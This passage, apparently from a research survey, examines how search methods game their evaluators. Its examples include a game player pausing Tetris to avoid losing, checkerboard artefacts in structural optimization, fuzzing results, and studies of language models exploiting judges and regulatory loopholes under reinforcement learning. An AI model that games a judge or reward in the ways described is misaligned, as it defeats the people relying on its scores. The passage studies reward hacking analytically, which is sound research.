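which means that any request in the first 5 time units must get an answer within 10. The test replaces this with the statement that no request occurs during those 5 units. If a recorded run satisfies the replacement, its success on the original requirement says nothing about how the system answers requests.

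A vacuous pass is gaming when a search uses the check to choose the design, as synthesis does. If an engineer designed the system for other reasons, the pass is merely an error in the check. A vacuity test would catch the controller in the small maze, because the assumption fails in every run. It could miss a controller that behaves well in most runs but blocks the obstacle in unusual circumstances.

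### Proofs from contradictory axioms

An automated theorem prover searches for a proof of a statement from given axioms. If the axioms contradict each other, it can prove any statement. Suppose the axioms imply both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement. P implies "P or Q", and "P or Q" together with not-P implies Q.

Many provers work by refutation, which means they add the negation of the statement to be proved to the axioms and look for a contradiction. If the axioms already contradict each other, the prover may find that contradiction without using the statement, and it will still report a proof.

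The best-known case is Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, an attempt to prove logically that God exists. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) recounts experiments by Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo in which the prover Leo-II found Gödel's original axioms inconsistent. The logician Dana Scott had made a small change when he transcribed Gödel's notes, and his version avoids the contradiction.

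The error resembles vacuity. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily entails all the thing's other properties, but he left out the condition that the thing must have the essence itself. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

1. Take a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. Since nothing has it, "whatever has this property also has that one" is true of any other property. The empty property is therefore an essence of everything.
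2. In Gödel's system, a thing exists necessarily if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something. The empty property can't belong to anything, so nothing can exist necessarily.
3. One of Gödel's axioms makes necessary existence a "positive" property.
4. Other axioms imply that every positive property could belong to something, which contradicts step 2.

*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) derives the inconsistency again in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

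Leo-II exposed an error here rather than gaming the task, since the researchers were investigating the argument and a contradiction was a useful result. If someone had asked only for a proof of God's existence from the original axioms and accepted any proof, one that relied on the contradiction would have been an exploit. A simple precaution is to run the prover on the opposite conclusion too, because if it proves both, neither proof supports its conclusion.

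Large collections of axioms are also prone to contradictions. SUMO is an ontology that expresses common-sense knowledge in logic so that a prover can use it to answer questions. In *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory*, Brown, Pease and Urban (2023) extended their earlier search for contradictions in SUMO to some of its more complex statements. They too set out to find errors. A contradiction harms someone who relies on the answers only if the prover reaches it before finding a legitimate proof or running out of time.

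### A Nintendo player that paused the game

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, described a program that plays Nintendo games by searching over button presses. He published it at a humorous conference, but the software is real. The program builds its candidates from random snippets of Murphy's own play and sometimes replaces bad ones with altered copies of the best, so it is closer to evolutionary search than an ordinary planner is. Unusually, it learned its scoring rule from a recording.

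The console has 2,048 bytes of general memory. The program looked for lists of bytes that tended to rise as Murphy played, comparing the bytes in each list in order of importance, so world 2, level 1 ranks above world 1, level 4. The search kept 40 possible futures, each up to 800 frames of button presses, or about 13 seconds. It ran them in an emulator, chose the most promising next 10 frames and repeated.

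In Tetris, the program placed pieces badly and never completed a line. Murphy suggests that it stacked them quickly because each placed piece earns a few points. Just before a piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. The program could press the pause button because Murphy had needed that button to get through the opening menus.

The program also paused Bubble Bobble, a game in which the player has to trap monsters in bubbles. It once paused for about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds, until the search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy thinks a paused game probably looked like modest progress because a byte that tracks the music was still rising.

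The Tetris pause is gaming if the goal is to play Tetris, because it avoids losing by not playing. In Bubble Bobble, the pause gave the search time to find a better move, and play continued. Banning the pause button would have prevented both uses, and Murphy was reluctant to ban it.

Counters that rise by themselves caused a similar problem during development. Waiting usually improved some part of the score, so at times the search filled up with futures that consisted only of waiting. Murphy limited how much weight any snippet could gain and kept some futures completely random. Other faults gave the program nothing to exploit. In The Karate Kid, a player wins by reducing the opponent's health, but the score could track only numbers that go up, so it left out the main aim of the fight.

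### Checkerboards in structural design

Engineers use topology optimization to decide where to put material in a part such as a bracket. They divide the available space into a grid of small squares, called elements, and give each one a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The program then looks for the stiffest part that a fixed amount of material allows. This usually means minimizing

compliance = Σ fᵢuᵢ

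where fᵢ is the load at point i and uᵢ is how far that point moves in the direction of the load. The optimizer computes how the compliance would change with each density. It then adds material where that helps most and removes it where it helps least. It follows a gradient, but it involves no neural network and needs no random changes.

With the simplest elements, the result often contains regions where solid and empty squares alternate like a checkerboard. In 1995 Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund showed by calculation that the model overestimates the stiffness of this pattern. The model represents movement only at the corners of the squares, and two solid squares that touch at a corner share that point, so the model treats them as firmly joined, although real squares that met only at a point would separate.

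The model makes a large checkerboard half as stiff as a solid sheet in every direction, when its real stiffness is close to zero. Suppose the board stretches evenly. In each solid square, the forces at opposite corners are then equal and opposite. Each corner inside the board joins two diagonally adjacent solid squares, so their forces on it cancel and the stretched board is in balance. Every solid square therefore resists as much as it would in a solid sheet, and half the squares are solid. Stripes made from the same amount of material would also be half as stiff as the sheet along their length, but would have no stiffness across it.

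The gradient can lead the optimizer to this pattern in small steps. A common rule gives an element of density ρ a stiffness of ρ³ times that of solid material, which discourages half-dense squares that nobody can manufacture. If neighbouring squares alternate between densities of ½ + δ and ½ − δ, the model's average stiffness is

½ × [(½ + δ)³ + (½ − δ)³] = ⅛ + (3/2)δ²

Stiffness rises from one eighth that of solid material for an even grey sheet (δ = 0) to one half for a full checkerboard (δ = ½). Every increase in δ raises the score, although the amount of material stays the same. The rule is supposed to reward the separation of solid from empty regions, since that is how bars and holes form. But the model also wrongly rewards it at the scale of single squares, where its description of movement is too coarse.

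This is a clear case of gaming. The engineer wants a stiff part, and the optimizer produces a pattern that is stiff only in the model. It resembles the swimmers that gained energy from Sims's coarse time steps, except that here the model is coarse in space.

Elements with extra points along their edges describe the contact between squares better, but they don't always prevent the pattern. Engineers also use filters that average over neighbouring squares. One type replaces each density with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it before calculating the stiffness. In a checkerboard, the block around a solid square contains five solid squares out of nine, and the block around an empty square contains four. The densities become 5/9 and 4/9, and the average stiffness falls from 50% of that of solid material to about 13%. An even grey sheet already has 12.5%, so the checkerboard loses almost all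 of its advantage. However, the filter also blurs the edges of real bars and penalizes details only one square wide.

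## Fuzzing and search-based software testing

Software testers use search to find flaws on purpose, rewarding it for making a program fail. In almost every case described so far, the search was supposed to produce something else, and the flaw it found was unwelcome. Decades of software testing results give some idea of how many flaws ordinary software contains and how much searching it takes to find them.

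### Random characters

*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) reports that testers have known since the 1950s, when programmers used punch cards, that random input exposes faults. The modern name for this, fuzzing, comes from an experiment by Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989). *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* recounts that the experiment began when one of them was working from home over a telephone line on a stormy night and the rain put stray characters into his commands. He expected the noise, but not that it would crash basic programs.

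The three wrote a program called fuzz that produces streams of random characters. They fed these streams to 88 Unix utilities, the standard programs for jobs such as editing text, sending mail and compiling code. Most streams were between 1,000 and 100,000 characters long. A utility failed if it crashed or hung, meaning it seemed to run forever. Every other result counted as a success, even if the output was wrong.

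Barton Miller repeated the study several times with different colleagues. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) describes tests from 2020, which the table compares with the first study.

| Study | System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | VAX | 85 | 25 | 29% |
| First | Sun | 83 | 21 | 25% |
| First | HP | 75 | 25 | 33% |
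| First | Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| First | AIX | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| First | Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26% |
| 2020 | Linux | 74 | 9 | 12% |
| 2020 | macOS | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 15 | 19% |

The fuzz program chose inputs without using any information about the utility it was testing or the results of earlier inputs. This blind sampling still broke about a quarter to a third of the utilities on every system in the first study. One of the bugs came from the same careless programming practice that had let the Internet worm of 1988 into other computers.

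*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) reported that when the group repeated its tests, every system it had tested before had become more reliable. But on the worst system, over 40% of the basic programs failed, Miller wrote in his announcement of the results. The group also tested network services and could not crash any of them.

The failure rates in 2020 were higher than the 9% found on Linux in 1995 and the 7% found on macOS in 2006, partly because the inputs were larger. The earlier studies used inputs of at most 100 kilobytes, while those in 2020 went up to about 100 megabytes. Three of the nine failures on Linux needed more than 100 kilobytes. Without them the rate would have been 8%, about the same as in 1995. On macOS, four of the 12 failures needed the larger inputs, and without them the rate would have been about 11%.

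Bison, a tool for building compilers, hung on a file that contained only a single carriage return. Some of the bugs were recent, but the one that crashed ctags, a tool that indexes source code, dated from 1994, so random input could probably have triggered it for 26 years.

### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects structured input. In the 1995 study, Miller's group sent random data to programs that used the X Window graphics system, which communicates in messages with a fixed format. Most of the data got no further than the code that reads the messages. As the researchers made the messages more valid, the messages reached deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs.

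Coverage-guided fuzzers find much of this structure without a description of the format. AFL and LibFuzzer, two of the best known, work roughly as follows:

1. The fuzzer takes an input from its collection, which may begin with a few example files.
2. It changes the input at random, for example by flipping some bits or copying a stretch of it.
3. It runs the program on the new input and records which branches of the code the program takes.
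4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.
5. If the program takes a branch that no earlier input reached, or takes a known branch markedly more often, the new input joins the collection. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

Coverage-guided fuzzing is an evolutionary algorithm that selects for novelty, much like Stanley's novelty search. Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing* that coverage feedback lets the fuzzer reach gradually deeper into the code. For instance, if a program checks a four-letter marker one letter at a time, each correct letter opens a new branch, so the fuzzer can keep that input and look for the next letter.

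In 2014, Michał Zalewski, who wrote AFL, gave it a program that decodes JPEG images and a single starting file that contained the word "hello". After about six hours on an eight-core computer, AFL had produced a valid image, a blank grey strip. Its only information about the JPEG format was which branches of the decoder each attempt had reached.

A crash is a crude sign of failure, and testers commonly improve on it in two ways. One is to add checks, called sanitizers, that stop the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its own memory. The other is to compare the outputs of programs that should agree. Csmith, which Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described in 2011, writes random but valid C programs and compiles each one with several compilers. If the compiled versions produce different results, at least one compiler is wrong. Csmith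 does not use coverage or any other feedback.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness, was a partial exception, because its wrong-code errors were all in parts the proof did not cover.

The largest record of fuzzing comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google started in 2016 for open-source software. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects in its first five months, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. It was processing 10 trillion inputs a day. If it had run at that rate for all five months, it would have used about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug.

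According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, or about 50 bugs per project in software already in use. The projects are not a random sample, but they give a much broader picture of how common flaws are than any collection of anecdotes about evolutionary search.

### Turning a needle in a haystack into a slope

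Coverage does not help when a program makes a single exact comparison. Suppose a bug lies behind the condition x = 1,234,567, where x is a 32-bit whole number that the tester can choose. A random value has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of meeting the condition. The value 1,234,566 takes the same branch as 5, so the fuzzer does not keep it as a closer match.

Search-based testing gives partial credit for near misses. It scores each input by its branch distance, which measures how far the program was from taking the desired branch:

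- For a = b, the distance is |a − b|.
- For a ≤ b, it is a − b if a is larger, and 0 otherwise.
- If two conditions must both hold, it is the sum of their distances.
- If either condition is enough, it is the smaller of the two.

A simple search can now use the distance to find the bug. It starts at x = 0 and tries a step of 1, then 2, then 4, and keeps doubling the step as long as the distance shrinks. When a step makes the distance grow, the search rejects it and resets the step to 1, in whichever direction helps. This reaches 1,234,567 after about 110 runs of the program, compared with an average of over four billion for random values.

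The desired branch is often inside other branches, which the program has to take first. Testers then minimize

score = number of outer branches still missed + d/(d + 1)

where d is the distance at the point where the program turned the wrong way. The fraction is always below 1, so getting past another outer branch is worth more than any improvement at the current one.

The slope exists only if the condition being tested reflects how close an input came. If a programmer stores the result of the comparison in a variable, `ok`, and tests that variable later, `ok` can only be true or false, so 1,234,566 again scores no better than 5. Testers can sometimes rewrite the program so that the condition compares the numbers again. Another remedy is white-box fuzzing, which Böhme and Cadar describe as analysing the code and using a constraint solver to find inputs for particular paths. A solver can derive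 1,234,567 directly from the condition.

Webb Miller and David Spooner proposed using numerical optimization to generate test data in 1976. Bogdan Korel described a search with growing steps, much like the one above, in 1990. Robert Feldt came to the subject through the overflow that his search for an aircraft brake had exposed. He and his colleagues later looked for sets of tests that differ from each other as much as possible, which may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

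The brake example shows how much the choice of score affects whether a search reaches a flaw. Feldt's score fell as the force grew towards the overflow, which guided the search away from it. A tester looking for the overflow would instead score how close the force came to the largest number the computer could store. That score would rise as the force grew, guiding the search towards the same flaw in the same simulator.

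### An attack found by exhaustive search

A search can also find a flaw by going through every possibility. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol with which two computer users can confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt a message for a user but only that user can read it. Each user also picks a nonce, a random number for one occasion. Leaving out the steps that fetch the keys, the protocol has three messages:

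1. A sends B a nonce and A's name, encrypted for B.
2. B returns A's nonce together with a nonce of B's own, encrypted for A.
3. A returns B's nonce, encrypted for B.

Only B can read the first message and only A can read the second, so each seems to have proved who they are. Seventeen years after the protocol was published, Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that this is wrong. In the meantime, someone had published a proof that the protocol was correct.

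Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) describes the search. Lowe wrote a model of A, B and an intruder, I, who can intercept messages, replay them and compose new ones from any nonces he has learned. The intruder is also an ordinary user of the network, so other users may contact him. FDR, a model checker, then tested whether any sequence of events in the model let B complete a session with A when A had never tried to start one with B. It found such a sequence:

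1. A starts a session with I and sends him a nonce.
2. I passes the nonce on to B in A's name.
3. B replies with both nonces, encrypted for A. I cannot read this reply, so he forwards it to A.
4. A takes it for I's answer, decrypts it and sends B's nonce to I.
5. I sends B's nonce to B, who now believes he is talking to A.

Lowe points out that if B were a bank, the intruder I could then order a transfer from A's account. The repair adds B's name to the second message, so A would notice that a reply supposedly from I names B.

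FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system with one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply an attack on this small one. Fuzzing could not have given that assurance, because a fuzzer that finds nothing may not have run for long enough.

The assurance covers only the model, in which the intruder cannot guess a nonce or break the encryption. Finding the attack also depended on how Lowe modelled the intruder. The attack begins when A willingly contacts I, so even a thorough search would have missed it if I had not been a legitimate user. With I modelled as one, a short automatic check found the attack, which specialists had overlooked for 17 years.

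### Tax schemes against auditors

In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) applied evolutionary search to rules that people enforce. Their motivation was that when authorities change the law or their audits to stop one scheme, another, possibly more profitable, often replaces it.

Their algorithm evolves tax schemes and audit policies together. A scheme is a sequence of transactions, and it scores well if it lowers the tax bill without attracting an audit. An audit policy determines which signs of evasion count, and it scores well if it catches the current schemes. The researchers tested the algorithm on iBOB, a known scheme in which a taxpayer uses partnerships to raise an asset's recorded cost so that selling the asset shows little or no taxable gain.

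Hemberg and colleagues report that the schemes and audit policies oscillated, as predators and prey do when they evolve together. When an audit policy catches the common form of a scheme, other forms gain an advantage and spread, and then an audit policy aimed at those forms does better.

This is closer to gaming than fuzzing is, because a scheme scores well for keeping money, not for exposing the flaw in the law that lets it do so. But the researchers tested their model on a scheme that investigators already understood. Their result supports the idea that selection for low tax can find such a loophole, but gives little evidence of how many loopholes a real tax code contains.

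### The cost of the next discovery

A fuzzer usually finds many bugs soon after it starts on a new program and then slows down. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, measured this with AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs. More machines found the same bugs proportionally faster. LibFuzzer crashed 166 runs in just under six hours on one machine, and on 512 machines it would have needed less than a minute. But when they added machines to find more bugs in the same time, each doubling of the number of machines brought only roughly as many new bugs as the previous doubling.

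Their explanation starts from the formula for blind sampling, summed over all the bugs in a program. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a fuzzer's inputs each have a 1 in a million chance of triggering any given bug in a group of five, a 1 in ten million chance for a second group of five, a 1 in a hundred million chance for a third, and so on. With ten million inputs, the fuzzer finds about nine bugs on average: nearly all of the first group, 63% of the second, and occasionally one from the rest. With a hundred million it finds about 14, and each tenfold increase after that adds about five.

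The result depends on how the probabilities are spread. If a program has few very rare bugs, the returns fall even faster. On the network tool Wireshark, AFL covered no more code with 64 machines than with eight. On libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage unexpectedly jumped during a longer run and then settled into a new steady rise. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing their recorded times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share their finds instantly, so a real run would take more computing than they estimated.

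This difficulty matters most to defenders, who want to find every flaw. A search that games its evaluator needs only one exploit that raises its score, and it usually finds the easiest one early.

Some bugs survive because the fuzzer never runs the code that contains them. A fuzzer reaches a library's functions through a fuzz target, or harness, a small program that somebody has to write. If no harness calls a function, fuzzing cannot trigger its bugs, however many machines are used. In 2024 Google's researchers used a language model to write new fuzz targets, which exposed 26 vulnerabilities that Google said could not have been discovered without them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that one had been present for two decades in OpenSSL, a library that most secure websites rely on. According to SC Media, the improved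 method let fuzzers reach more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects.

A 2026 finding shows that a harness can exist and still not work. *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, a report by the bug-hunting developers at FuzzingBrain, lists another OpenSSL fault that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. It came to light when the developers repaired broken harnesses. The fault was minor, and OpenSSL has since fixed it.

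Language-model agents can also look for bugs by reading code instead of running it on random inputs. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that this has helped find vulnerabilities faster. They add that such agents often report bugs that do not exist, and that continuous scanning with the strongest models is too expensive for most projects. OSS-Fuzz therefore still runs alongside these agents.

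These discoveries are a reason for caution about any evaluator in which a long search seems to have found no flaw. Even a strong search may have had no way to reach one.

### When a crash earns a score

The fuzzing results bear mainly on the first condition of the conditional claim, that a search can reach a flaw. They show that ordinary software commonly has flaws that a search can find with little compute and no understanding of the program, and simulators and test scripts are ordinary software too. Fuzzing does not test the second condition, that exploiting the flaw scores higher than the intended solution, because in fuzzing a crash is a success by definition.

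In most other searches, a crash ends the run and earns nothing, so selection works against it. Two earlier cases were exceptions because of how the evaluator treated crashes. The tic-tac-toe player won when its opponents ran out of memory, and GenProg's test code for php discarded the record of a script's crash. The number of crashes in a simulator therefore does not reliably indicate how many of its flaws a search would exploit.

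It is not an upper limit either, because a fuzzer that looks for crashes cannot count flaws that raise a score without any visible failure, and those are the flaws most useful to a search. The sorting program that returned an empty list ran without crashing and would have passed Miller's tests. So would a simulator that gives a swimming creature free energy.

Fuzzers are also an example of strong search with little gaming. A fuzzer could game its evaluator by producing crashes that are not real bugs, but Kilian and Ingram put the rate of false reports from OSS-Fuzz near zero. This is Google's own description of its service, but the low rate makes sense because anyone can rerun the saved input and watch the program fail, and a program that crashes on bad input nearly always has a bug.

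Coverage would be much easier to game if testers treated it as the goal. A test that runs every line of a program but never checks a result achieves full line coverage and detects only crashes. AFL avoids this problem because it uses coverage only to decide which inputs to keep and mutate. It keeps an input that reaches new code without causing a failure, but does not report it as a bug.

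## What changes and what stays when the search method changes

The table sorts the main exploits by the kind of search that found them and by what it varied. A dagger (†) marks cases with no neural network in the search, the candidate or the evaluator.

| Thing searched | Evolution | Planning or exact search | Gradient descent | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Q*bert player; Doom player that stopped its enemies firing | – | Map-maker that hid photographs in its maps | Lego arm; NetHack player that hallucinated its goal |
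| Program | Sorting program that returned nothing †; aircraft brake †; cache policy that kept everything | Kali's deletions † | – | – |
| Circuit | Radio † | – | – | – |
| Shape | 20-metre lens †; carbon atoms at one point †; Sims's falling creatures | – | Checkerboard † | – |
| Plan | Paused Tetris game † | Maze robot that blocked the obstacle † | – | – |

Nine of the 16 cases have no neural part, and they cover three of the four methods. Eurisko's H59, which fits none of the columns, had no neural part either. So gaming doesn't need a neural network. But we can't tell from the table which method produces gaming more often, because it lists only cases where gaming occurred. And because both reinforcement-learning cases searched for networks, any difference between them and the other columns might come from what was searched for rather than from the method.

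CycleGAN, the map-maker, is a system of neural networks that Dharna and colleagues describe. Its developers trained it by gradient descent to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and scored it partly on how closely the final photograph matched the original. A map normally leaves out most of a photograph's detail, so a close match should have been impossible. CycleGAN achieved one by encoding that detail in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

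### Walking without feet

It is more informative to compare different methods on similar tasks. Cully and colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot using MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each of many categories. They defined the categories by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and assumed that the category in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. But the search found a gait for it, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

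Batra and colleagues (2024) were similarly surprised by a simulated humanoid. Trials of such robots usually end when the torso drops below a set height, but the researchers removed that rule and searched for varied gaits, again sorted by foot contact. The humanoid immediately fell over and moved along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

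Dharna and colleagues infer from the elbow gait and the hip slide that reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms "routinely discover similar exploits", and that creativity and even mischief are the norm for AI agents. The two examples support a weaker conclusion. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow gait among unexpected but valid solutions, because the researchers had asked for fast movement without the feet and the robot did that. Batra and colleagues removed the height rule to see what would appear, so the hip slide was also valid, and would be an exploit only to someone who wanted upright walking.

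The two methods also overlap. Batra and colleagues trained their networks with reinforcement learning, but their algorithm builds on novelty search and, like MAP-Elites, collects different behaviours. Both teams also measured foot contact without counting contact by elbows or hips. That shared measure could explain why the results were alike, without any general fact about search. A single pair of studies, picked because their results were alike, also can't show that such results are routine.

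The height rule does show how a search method can affect gaming indirectly. Reinforcement learning credits each action with the reward collected during the rest of the trial. If a robot takes ten good steps, falls and then thrashes on the ground, the thrashing lowers the credit for the steps. Ending the trial at the fall avoids this, but it also stops the search from discovering the hip slide. A search that scores only whole trials has less need of the rule, although researchers often keep it to save computing time.

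Sims's falling creatures also have a later counterpart in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018), in which David Ha let an algorithm adjust the limbs of a simulated two-legged walker while it learned to control them. On a course with obstacles, hills and pits, the walker generally developed longer, thinner legs, but the lower part of its rear leg became thicker, which helped its stability. It learned the task in 30% of the time the original body needed and scored slightly higher, averaging 335 against 313.

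These walkers were valid solutions, unlike Sims's towers, but the tests differed, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is less prone to falling over. A tower can gain ground by toppling only once, which scores well in a ten-second test but poorly on a long course with pits.

### Four searches through the same rules

A controlled comparison gives every method the same evaluator and the same number of attempts. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) does this with 72 simulated institutions, each with written rules and a way to earn points. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations from before certain known loopholes were closed. Another 20 have loopholes planted by the researchers, and the last 20 move the planted loopholes to fictional worlds.

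A language model wrote plans for earning points without being told to look for loopholes. A second model translated each plan into a fixed set of actions and calculated the score. When a plan exploited a loophole, the main procedure added a rule against it, so the search had to find another.

Each method could try 60 plans per institution:

- Reinforcement learning wrote ten rounds of six plans and adjusted the model's weights after each round.
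- Repeated prompting also added the new rules to the prompt in each round, but left the weights alone.
- The evolutionary search kept a population of plans. It chose two parents, favouring high scorers, had the language model combine and alter them, and retained the best plans.
- Best-of-n sampling wrote all 60 plans at once, with no feedback.

The table gives the average share of known loopholes that each method found. The last column is the average of the other three columns, weighted by the number of institutions.

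| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted, fictional worlds | All 72 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 56% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% | 55% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% | 53% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 46% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that reinforcement learning did best on real regulations. But over all 72 institutions it is almost level with evolutionary search, and in the fictional worlds even plain sampling did better than reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues explain that an institution with a planted loophole has one main weakness, so there is little left to gain after a method finds it. Alternatively, the language model may have read about the real loopholes, and reinforcement learning may have been better at drawing out that knowledge. But training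 on the real regulations also helped with the planted loopholes, which suggests that the model learned something more general.

On real regulations, the first successful plan covered 44% of loopholes with reinforcement learning and 43% with evolution, the two leading methods. Reinforcement learning did better than evolution later, as the added rules closed the earlier routes.

The methods also found different kinds of plan. A language model rated the plans for real regulations on a scale from 1 to 4. Plans from reinforcement learning got 2.8 for feasibility, and evolutionary plans got 1.9. The evolutionary plans got a higher rating for harm. Liu and colleagues attribute this to invented details about the institutions. Since selection kept these plans, the simulator presumably scored them well, so some may have exploited the simulator rather than the regulation.

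Plans that combine many tricks score higher on the measure. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten known loopholes. It included hidden-city tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. It also included carrying only hand luggage, because checked bags would travel on to the final destination. Human annotators agreed with the automatic matching on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, so the matching seems reasonably sound.

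A language model wrote every candidate in this experiment, including those in the evolutionary search. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of using the scores differently, but can't show how a search with no neural part would have performed.

### Which flaw comes first

An evaluator may have many flaws that a given search never uses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They used GRPO to train a small language model on maths problems, with other language models judging whether its answers matched the correct ones. Some of these judges accepted an answer that contained only an opening brace, or only the words "Thought process:", as correct.

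For each such pattern they calculated its exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of answers in each training step (256), p is the share of the model's answers that follow the pattern before training, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that makes up 0.3% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns only about 0.7, even though it fools the judge more often when it appears.

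The model produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added 14 patterns to some of its preliminary training examples at different rates. They then made 36 main training runs with seven judges, including three runs without added patterns. The model exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted that pattern in six of the 12, and the model's own frequency alone in two. Lyu and colleagues also made six runs with only two patterns each, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure gave the correct prediction in all six.

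In four of the six runs with two exploit patterns, the first to appear was the one the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the other pattern overtook it, after 10, 20 and 130 steps. Once most answers used the first exploit, an answer could score above average only by using something the judge accepted more often. The starting model and the judge together determined which exploit appeared first, and the judge's acceptance rate mattered more afterwards.

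A Minecraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe also shows the effect of the starting point. A glitch in the game displays an item in the player's inventory before the player has made it, and this earned the reward for getting the item. A network that had learned from a broad collection of human play used the glitch when researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning. A second network, which had additional training on the first few minutes of play, did not. Its developers suggested that it was already better at making the basic items properly. The glitch gave an immediate reward but no usable tool, so a network that could go on to make better items would earn less reward overall by using it.

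Lyu and colleagues did not test an evolutionary search, but nothing in the exposure formula is specific to reinforcement learning. It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of producing an exploit, as in blind sampling, and adds the chance that the evaluator accepts it.

One result looks more specific to GRPO, because exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted answer gets a weight of

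√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early on, judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems, which gives a weight of 1.7 to 2.0, and nearly two thirds on easy problems, which gives a weight of 0.7 to 0.8.

Much of this difference would remain with another search method. If a search used the total score, replacing an ordinary answer with one that always passed would gain about 0.8 points on a hard problem and 0.35 on an easy one. GRPO increases the ratio only slightly, from about 2.3 to 2.6. Exploits gain more on hard problems mainly because the intended solution is harder to find, which is the second condition of the conditional claim.

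### A new exploit in an old game

One research task in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a player for this task with a method called Motif, which added a reward based on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress in the game. Dharna and colleagues report that the player succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed.

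The player stayed on the first level instead of going down to find the Oracle. It killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made the character hallucinate. During hallucination, the game displays each monster as a different, random one at every step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the test counted that as success because it checked only what was displayed.

The flaw was already there when earlier algorithms attempted the task, but they did not find it. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the extra reward led to deeper exploration, which exposed the player to rarer parts of the game. Nobody appears to have tested this by removing the extra reward and counting how often the exploit appeared.

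Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a part of the video game Doom in which the player has to avoid fireballs. They then used the imitation as a simulator and tuned a very small network to play in it, using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns from the scores which directions of change are promising. In early experiments, CMA-ES found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the player moved in a way that made it disappear.

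None of this works in the real game. The imitation was unreliable in situations unlike those it had learned from, and the player could find these situations more easily because it could read the imitation's internal state. The search was non-neural, as it was for Sims's swimmers, but the flaw was in what a neural network had learned, not in a formula for motion. Replacing reinforcement learning with evolution does not fix such a flaw.

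### What depends on the method

The evaluator determines which flaws exist and how much exploiting each one raises the score, so very different search methods can find the same exploit. In program repair, GenProg, which uses evolutionary search, and RSRepair, which uses random edits, produced patches that did equally well on held-out tests. The search method has more influence on which flaws a search finds and in what order.

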